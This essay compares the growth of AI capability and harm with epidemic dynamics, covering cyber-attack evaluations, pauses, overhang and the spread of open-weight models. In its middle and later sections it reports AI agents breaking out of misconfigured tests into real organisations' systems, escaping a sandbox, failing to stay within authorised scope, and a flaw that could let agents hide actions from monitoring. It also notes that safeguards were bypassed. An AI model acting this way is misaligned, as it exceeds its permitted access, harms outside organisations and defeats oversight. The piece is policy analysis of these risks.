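Computer security tests show more clearly how results change from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

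The first Mythos Preview completed about 40% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, and it completed the full takeover in 3 in 10 attempts, while Opus 4.6 never did. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate on each from about 96% to about 98% would raise the takeover rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. That looks something like a threshold, although the takeover rate climbed over two versions and didn't jump from zero to certainty.

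Whether the harm also has a threshold depends on what an attacker wants. An attacker who needs control of the whole network gets nothing from a model that stops halfway, but an older model might have been enough for one who only wants to copy files from the first few machines. The attacker's budget also matters, since the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expects that more would have improved the results further.

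These tests also set the other factors in the formula to their most dangerous values. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. So a success rate of 6 in 10 estimates s when e is 1 and b is 0. The institute concluded that the first Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

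### When tests reach real systems

Some tests in 2026 accidentally changed e by leaving real computers within the models' reach. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. If the tests had been properly sealed off, the models could have shown the same skills without touching anybody else's computers.

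Capability was necessary too. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks two years before it tested Mythos Preview. If the same configuration error had given a 2024 model a route to the outside, the model probably could not have used it to break into a company.

Harm here looks more like a threshold function of capability than a proportional one, though whether crossing the threshold matters depends on the model's exposure to outside systems. A developer can therefore remove much of this risk by checking that its test environments are sealed, without making its models weaker. Delaying those checks becomes riskier as models improve, because each mistake can do more harm.

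### Defenders have the models too

Defenders also benefit when a model gets better at finding flaws. The AI Security Institute notes that they have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. If defenders also repair flaws faster, b rises along with s, and harm could stay level or fall while capability doubles.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan see a precedent in automated tools that have for years been better than people at finding certain security flaws. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, yet they became core tools of defence. Defenders had the advantage of full access to the systems they were testing, while attackers usually have to work from outside.

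The transition wasn't painless, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this one to be either. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk now.

These organisations are at risk partly because defenders must install a repair as well as find the flaw. Suppose a new model allows both attackers and defenders to find a flaw on the day a program is released. If a large technology company installs the repair after five days and a hospital after two hundred, the hospital is exposed for 40 times as long. Better models help both sides find flaws faster, but they don't by themselves give the hospital more technicians or permission to switch off its equipment for an update.

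Early access can help defenders. If they get the model 60 days before attackers do, the company finishes its repairs with 55 days to spare, but the hospital is still exposed for 140 days. Harm here depends on the difference between the speeds of attack and repair, so even a precise doubling time for attacking capability wouldn't give us a doubling time for harm.

### Does harm wait for adoption?

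Kapoor and Narayanan also make a broader argument, which they call AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world profoundly but gradually. Before a new capability affects society, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In their view, AI's benefits and risks come when people deploy it, not when developers create it, so societies have many chances to shape the result and needn't worry so much about the speed of technical progress.

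On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a shorter doubling time wouldn't make harm arrive much sooner. They say their forecast of slow change doesn't rely on progress stalling. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, predicted in 2021 what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say he mostly got even the direction wrong in his predictions about society, which they say he has conceded. Someone could therefore have known in advance how capability would grow and still have had little idea of the harm.

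Software development is a good place to test the argument, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub before and after they began using AI tools, and matches each with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the cumulative effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

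| Stage of production | After adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The 17-fold increase at the top shrinks to a 30% increase at the release stage. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had grown across four app marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A second study of GitHub, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), found a similar gap: AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, while output, measured in code contributions, rose 3.6%.

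Demirer and colleagues put the loss down to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage where the two matter equally, and with human effort fixed at 1, this gives

output = (0.5 · x^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3)

where x is the amount of AI work. Doubling x raises output by 21%. Increasing x without limit raises it by only 26%. Harm that depends on a process like this, such as the loss of jobs when companies reorganise around AI, would level off until somebody removed the bottleneck. It could then rise quickly, so the figures for 2026 may not hold for better tools that can also do the reviewing. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

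Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the argument is weaker for misuse, because attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A thief could use an AI agent against a bank within an afternoon, even if the bank needs two years to approve one for its own accounts. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore base their argument about misuse on the balance between attack and defence, and on society's ability to withstand attacks. In biology, for example, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, regardless of what AI models can do.

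The breaches during testing also challenge the claim that harm comes with deployment. They happened during a developer's own evaluations, so the harm didn't depend on customers adopting anything. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face in the same month. One could reply that connecting an agent to real systems is a kind of deployment, however brief or accidental. That would preserve the claim that harm comes with deployment, but it would mean giving up the claim that deployment is slow.

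The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI must be like earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but worries more about dangerous abilities that even the developers don't expect. If he is right, we can infer little about the next doubling in capability from a long record of harmless ones.

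Both sides could be right about different harms. Evidence from software suggests that effects which require thousands of organisations to change will lag far behind capability. Harm that needs only one capable system, one person or one poorly contained test can arrive as soon as the capability does. Some harm doesn't need frontier capability. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that flattering chatbots have damaged some users' mental health, which surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections hasn't materialised.

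### Counting incidents

A direct way to find the harm function would be to count the harm each year and compare it with capability. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Until 2022 it had recorded fewer than 100 a year. Booth (2026), in TIME, puts the growth in incidents between 2022 and 2024 at 50% a year.

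Recorded incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, which corresponds to doubling about every 19 months. If they had grown as fast as time horizons, even using the slow doubling time of 207 days, there would have been almost 800 in 2025. A logarithmic harm function fits poorly too, because it would have added about the same number of incidents each year, and the yearly increases have been getting larger. Since AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, recorded incidents per dollar of revenue have probably fallen.

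The database almost certainly doesn't record a constant share of incidents, though all of this assumes it does. If it had recorded 10% of all incidents in 2024 and 15.5% in 2025, the same increase would have appeared with no change in the true number. More journalists write about AI now than in 2022, and readers are quicker to blame it when something goes wrong. Human editors review each submission, and most submissions come from English-language media, so the database also misses many incidents from elsewhere. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years change as editors add old cases.

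The OECD's monitor automatically collects AI incidents from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. At that average, a year's count would be more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

Surveys of organisations depend less on news coverage. According to Shadow AI Watch, a website that describes Stanford's survey secondhand, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. If these figures are right, the harm became more concentrated without reaching a larger share of organisations, which isn't what one would expect of something that behaves like an infection.

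A count also gives a chatbot's offensive answer the same weight as a break-in at a hospital. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but people find it hard to agree on severity. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, and incomplete reports probably contributed to the disagreement.

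The most serious cases may also be the slowest to come to light. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns of under-reporting and cites two incidents, from May and June 2026, that became known only after the attack on Hugging Face. One was a breach of an Australian government health portal. COVID-19 deaths lagged behind infections by a few weeks, and epidemiologists could estimate that lag and allow for it. The delay in learning about an AI incident depends on when a company notices what its system has done and whether it tells anyone.

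## What can an intervention undo in each case?

A lockdown doesn't cure anyone. It reduces new infections, and the people who already have the virus leave the count by themselves, nearly all of them by recovering. Each day the number of infected people changes by

new infections − recoveries and deaths

Once lockdown had brought R below 1, recoveries outnumbered new infections and the epidemic shrank.

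AI capability has almost no outflow of this kind. A model's weights don't wear out, researchers don't forget a published method, and a chip runs for years. Halting AI development can stop capability from growing, but capability then stays at the level it has reached. The premise that intervention reverses growth therefore doesn't hold for AI capability, though intervention can still reduce access to a model and the danger the model poses.

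### What a week's delay costs in an epidemic

Suppose infections double every three days before a lockdown and halve every 14 days during it. The 14 days are only an illustration, but England's figures are close. Arnold and colleagues' 4% daily fall in cases implies a halving about every 17 days. An R of 0.68, with five and a half days per round of infection, implies a halving about every ten days.

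A week's delay takes a country from 1,000 new infections a day to about 5,000. To get back to 1,000, it needs as many halvings as the week held doublings, which is 7/3. At 14 days each, that takes about 33 days. In general,

extra days of restrictions = days of delay × (halving time ÷ doubling time)

so each day of delay costs nearly five days of restrictions.

After those 33 days, infections are back to their level when the country hesitated, and the epidemic can follow the course it would have taken with prompt action, 40 days late. But about 99,000 people have caught the virus during those 40 days (17,000 in the week of growth and 82,000 during the decline), and with a fatality rate of 1%, about 1,000 of them will die. A longer lockdown can reverse the growth in infections, but it can't reverse those deaths.

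### What a halt to AI development leaves in place

For AI capability, the halving time in this formula is infinite. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months. If a government waits a year before stopping development, the best system will be able to complete eight-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks. It will still be able to complete them whether the halt lasts one year or ten.

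Use of existing AI models could grow a good deal during a halt in training. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, suggests a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. If a company had been using 45% of its compute to serve customers, this rule would more than double the number of copies it could run for them on the first day. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that companies might generate training data in advance and that their staff would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

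Reversing AI capability would require destroying something, such as model weights or chips. A developer could delete a model's weights, but its staff would still know how to train the model again, probably with less compute than the first time. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal to destroy chips instead. The United States and China would agree to limit AI, and if the deal broke down, they would lose the computing power they had built since signing it. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both could build them in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. In an epidemic, infected people recover whether or not governments cooperate.

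A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off outside access within hours, while a lockdown takes weeks to halve infections. Cutting off access doesn't change what the model can do. If a developer has published the model's weights, it can't recall them.

A model can also become less dangerous at the same level of capability if people learn to control it better. Texas A&M University economist Li Gan models this possibility in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which divides the monthly risk of losing control of AI into the risk from using the current model and the risk from training a stronger one. A pause removes the training risk but not the risk from using the current model, while safety research reduces both.

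With numbers fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, the risk from an AI model halves about every eight months if 5% of compute goes to safety research, and every 2.9 months if all of it does. These are the closest equivalents of the 14-day halving time for infections. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces this risk, and if the research achieves nothing, the model stays as dangerous as it was.

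### Overhang

Suppose developers stop training larger models for a year while chip factories keep running. When training resumes, the developers have far more chips than when they stopped, and perhaps better algorithms. These unused chips and algorithms are called an overhang, and they can make progress faster after the pause than before it.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for what could happen after a pause. In one, capability quickly catches up with where it would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a one-year pause delays everything by a year. The post describes an outcome somewhere in between as more likely.

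Gan's model can show how much depends on the chips. Without a pause, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so extra compute doubles that speed every twelve months. (More capable AI also speeds up research, but this effect depends only on the level reached, so it cancels out of the comparison.) The research done by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, and reaching the higher level takes 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83, units of research.

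If the developer pauses for the first twelve months but keeps adding chips, it finishes in the month T for which

2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 1.83

which gives a T of about 23.2. If it also stops adding chips during the pause and resumes at the old pace afterwards, the whole schedule moves back by a year.

| What stops for 12 months | Finish | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 18 | None |
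| Capability research | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| Capability research and chip purchases | Month 30 | 12 months |

In this example, chips that accumulate during the pause recover nearly seven of the twelve months. A halt to chip purchases prevents this, and the lost time would be hard to make up because the AI industry builds slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a data centre that draws more than a gigawatt usually takes several years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. A company that orders nothing for a year therefore can't expect suppliers to fill two years' orders in the next.

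A pause at the leading developers alone probably wouldn't stop chip production, because the chip factories would still have other customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

People who oppose pausing AI often cite overhang. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay, replies that a pause would reduce demand for everything that drives progress, including chips, research and new staff. Many improvements have to happen in sequence, so they would still take time after the pause. The people who worry most about overhang also tend to think that the final, most dangerous stretch of AI progress would last only a year or two even without a pause. A pause would shorten the time for safety work in that stretch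 only if developers used up the overhang within months.

One reader responded with a calculation for a three-year pause. If chips improve 4-fold a year, they are 64 times as good by the end. If algorithms improve at the same rate and the largest training budget doubles every year, the first training run after the pause is effectively about 32,000 times as large as the last one before it.

This is probably too high even as an upper limit. Training compute has recently grown 5-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, three years without any pause would give a combined factor of about 5,400, and a pause is unlikely to make compute and algorithms improve faster than that. But the reader's concern still holds, because even a tenth of that factor in a single training run would amount to more than two years of progress.

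Much of the disagreement is about what a pause would cover. Another reader accepted the essay's reasoning for a pause on all AI research, but thought the only realistic pause was a cap on the largest training runs. Under such a cap, chips and algorithms would improve almost as fast as before.

AI Impacts adds that developers learn from each training run how to do the next, so a developer that skipped several steps would get less out of the chips it had saved up. It also points out that an overhang matters only if a restriction ends suddenly or somebody evades it. Regulators could avoid a sudden end by gradually raising a cap on training.

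History doesn't settle whether AI progress would catch up after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a search for past cases and concludes that overhang is uncommon. Land speed records partly caught up after a gap, but the faster progress didn't last. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that AI could be different, because most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

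Overhang can also make a pause less stable. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that, with the compute and software built up by then, a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord has a similar worry that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the forbidden level, ready to race when it lifts.

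Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a country six months behind a paused leader would need to catch up through a secret project. The project would take 12 months if it began at the start of the pause and 5.74 months if it began two years later, even though neither country's models would have improved in the meantime. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, but the catch-up time shrinks whenever compute keeps growing.

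Infections rebound after a lockdown too, but from a lower level. If a country with 5,000 infections a day locks down for 14 weeks, with the same halving time of 14 days, infections halve seven times, to about 40 a day. If everyone then returns to their old habits, infections take seven doublings, or 21 days, to reach 5,000 a day again. After a pause, AI progress resumes from the level at which it stopped, and with an overhang it is faster than before.

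The closest thing to an overhang in an epidemic is the group of people the lockdown protected from infection, who can still catch the virus. This is why Knock and colleagues warned of a larger second wave. But those people were already susceptible before the lockdown, so the lockdown doesn't add to the number of people the virus can infect, whereas new chips keep arriving during a pause in AI training.

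### The halts of 2026

In 2026, AI companies interrupted parts of their work several times. Customers probably noticed the suspension of Claude Fable 5 most. Anthropic launched it and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls and ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

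Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic left the core model unchanged and added a classifier, a separate AI program that detects requests using the reported technique and diverts them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted American organisations.

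The suspension cut off access at once, but it may not have removed even the ability that worried the government. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and another company's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, attackers could have used those models instead.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own post, "Path to Astra", describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.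 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run started.

The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. The company stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The changes applied to research environments, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes from the settings in which customers use its released models.

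Rivals carried on. During those 11 days, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, as Reuters and 9to5Google reported.

OpenAI used the time to improve its containment. It blocked internet access from its training environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out, which exposed several unknown software flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research said a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

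Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity evaluations, according to its post of 31 August. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving the model keeps it from the public, but OpenAI still has it unless the company deletes the weights, and its staff know how they made it.

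Even if every company had stopped for those 11 days, the effect on capability would have been small. With a doubling time of four months, time horizons grow by 6 or 7% in 11 days. In the epidemic example, infections fall to 58% of their starting level after 11 days of lockdown, or grow nearly 13-fold after 11 days without one, a difference of about 22 times. An AI pause would have to last about 18 months to make as large a difference to time horizons.

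Reed reports the argument that there is a large "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if new training stopped. That would reduce the economic cost of a pause, but harm from those models could also keep growing while capability did not improve.

### Choosing the level

A government that locks down late can still bring infections back down to any level it chooses by extending the lockdown. Extending a halt to AI development doesn't remove the models that already exist, so the halt's starting date determines which models people have to live with while it lasts.

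Suppose again that serious harm begins when the time horizon passes ten hours, about 13 months from now. A halt after 12 months holds the horizon at eight hours, so the harm doesn't start while the halt lasts. A halt after 14 months holds it at about eleven hours, so the harm continues unless somebody restricts access or improves the defences. Extending the later halt by a year wouldn't by itself stop the harm, because a halt doesn't shorten the horizon.

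Gan's *Risk Ceilings* finds a similar effect without a sharp threshold. In one case, safety research achieves nothing and the developer pauses for a year while its compute keeps growing. A pause at the start of the 18-month period lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the model in use during the pause is fairly safe and the developer, with more chips, later spends less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability, because a much more dangerous model stays in use for an extra year. An early pause could also raise it if the risk from training grows more than in proportion to its speed, because the developer would train faster after the pause to catch up.

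Irreversibility therefore strengthens one part of the case for early action. If a certain level of AI capability is too dangerous to live with, development has to stop before reaching it, because a later halt won't lower capability, however long it lasts. This argument is much weaker for someone who thinks that level is still far away, or who expects developers to keep the dangerous models on their own servers and control who uses them.

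## Does acting later cost more once more actors have capable systems?

If AI development halted, capability would stop rising, but the number of actors who have it could keep growing. The quantity in AI most like an infection count is the number of actors with a system that can do a particular thing, such as break into a weakly defended company network. Both are counts of separate cases, with zero meaning none. A government that wants to control the capability may have to deal with every actor that has it, and unlike infected people, who recover, actors keep the capability.

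This spread of a given capability to more actors is called proliferation. An actor can build a capable system or run one that somebody else built. Building a frontier model takes a huge computing cluster and skilled staff, while running an open-weight model takes a download and some rented chips. The number of actors who can build a system therefore grows very differently from the number who can run one.

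### The falling cost of building

If gains in algorithmic efficiency cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes

ln(10) / ln(g) years

The standard estimate, which Anson Ho and others published in 2024, puts g at about 3. The follow-up by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to give each model a capability score, C, and assumed that

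C = k · ln F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models within the same family, as Whitfill and colleagues did. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the result depends heavily on the family. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

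The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, got much higher estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the least compute any developer has used to reach each level of capability, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. These rates describe how fast followers catch up, which is what matters for proliferation. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leaders' models.

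| Estimate of g | Time for a tenfold fall | Fall after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ho and others, 2024) | 2.1 years | 9-fold |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.3 years | 36-fold |
| 16 (MIRI, median) | 0.8 years | 256-fold |
| 60 (MIRI, weighted average) | 0.6 years | 3,600-fold |

None of these numbers deserves much trust. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter shows how easily the catch-up method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year. The post's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

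The gains may also be smaller for developers with less compute. The same post describes an experiment in which a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements work like this, the ability to build capable systems would spread more slowly than the table suggests.

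### What a fixed threshold covers

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Regulators can also classify a model as risky on other, less concrete grounds.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to build today, so the rule covers everyone who can build it. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year, developers can build it with 10^25 operations after 2.1 years and stay under the threshold from then on. If it falls by a factor of six each year, this takes 1.3 years, and by a factor of 60, less than seven months. The regulator could lower the threshold to 10^24 to keep covering the capability, but that would also cover many older and weaker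 models.

Something like this has already happened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which scores 126 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 and scores 146. Kimi K2.5, released the following month by the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 and scores 148, close to GPT-5's 150. The compute threshold by itself covers GPT-4 but not the two later, more capable models.

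### Counting the builders

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because training budgets keep growing. In March 2023, GPT-4 became the first model to pass 10^25 training operations. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models and suspected that up to 22 others might qualify. But the 33 came from only about twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had built 19 of them. A government negotiating with developers would have had far fewer parties to deal with than there were models.

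Records go back further for a lower threshold. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts two models trained with more than 10^23 operations in 2017, five in 2020, 32 in 2022 and 127 in 2024, with 94 more that probably qualify. The confirmed count doubled about every 14 months, much more slowly than time horizons did.

Forecasts don't show a steady exponential either. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. From about 30 in April 2025, the median implies a doubling every year and a half. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. That is three doublings in the first two years and about one and a half in the next two. Under other assumptions about investment,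 the 2030 figure ranges from about 60 to over 500.

Both forecasts use only publicly known models that meet Epoch AI's notability criteria, so they leave out secret projects and many smaller models. They also count models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, not models that reach a fixed capability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^24 in two years, so a count of models with that capability would have to include many trained with far less than 10^26. The number of developers able to build today's best model is therefore likely to grow faster than either forecast implies, though neither shows how much faster.

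### Running somebody else's model

Most people who want a capable model will use one that someone else built. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This estimate counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers haven't seen, and because companies sometimes keep their best closed models unreleased.

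Open-weight models lag closed ones by a similar amount on computer security tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. It compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, did about as well on short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the simulated attack.

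It isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on security tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in this field at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI's comparison can't show how long open-weight developers will take to match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

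Even a model that trails the frontier by half a year can be useful to an attacker. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. It also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. So a capability that is first available only through a company's own service may be available after about half a year to anyone who can rent a server, and not long after that to anyone with a good gaming computer.

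### Why nobody can recall the weights

The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban users and improve its safeguards when somebody bypasses them. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. As AISI explains, a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. People can make private copies, remove the safeguards and share the result. Taking down the original download page doesn't remove those copies.

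Safeguards inside an open-weight model may not be much of an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's security tasks, but it usually complied after the testers asked a few more times. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

The same permanence is part of why open-weight models are valuable. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company, and no supplier can change or withdraw it later. Researchers can study the model's internals. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A restriction on publishing would therefore limit these benefits from the first day, even if no dangerous model ever appeared.

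Theft also spreads capability. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it, and the developer may not notice because it still has the original. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so the theft would add one actor. If the thief published the weights, the effect would be the same as if the developer had published them.

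A developer can imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Epoch AI recounts an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT and took 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could imitate a model that took 10^26 operations with 3 × 10^24, not counting the larger model's training, which is usually left out. DistilBERT was small by today's standards, and a frontier model may be harder to imitate. Closed developers can try to block customers who collect outputs on a large scale, but they can't sell access to a model without showing customers some of its outputs. Because an imitator needs a stronger model to copy, distillation shortens its lag but doesn't put it ahead.

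### A cost that jumps

Health officials can contain a small outbreak by finding the people each patient has met and asking them to stay at home. If each patient has 10 contacts and officials can trace 1,000 contacts a day, they can keep up with 100 new cases a day. If there are 25 new cases a day now and that number doubles every four days, officials will fall behind after eight days. Until then, their work grows in proportion to cases. After that, they miss a growing share of contacts and need broader measures, such as a lockdown.

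An agreement not to publish a dangerous model's weights is different because a single defector can break it. If each party has a 95% chance of keeping the agreement for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% for three parties (0.95^3), 54% for twelve, and 8% for fifty. In practice the parties would watch each other, and one that expected a rival to publish might publish first. This is the strongest argument that proliferation makes delay harmful, since every new builder is another party that could publish.

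Controlling a model becomes much harder once its weights are published. A government that may have needed to persuade three companies before publication would then have to police everyone with suitable hardware, which is close to impossible, or focus on protecting potential targets instead. Waiting another year after publication makes little difference to control of that model, because hardly any control remains.

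The harm from delay doesn't have to compound. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model, after which it can no longer be controlled. The chance that this happens during a six-month delay is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. A second six months adds only 25 percentage points, since the weights may already have been published. In March 2020, by contrast, the second week of delay did far more harm than the first. The harm would grow like that here only if the monthly risk rose quickly, for example because more developers kept acquiring the model.

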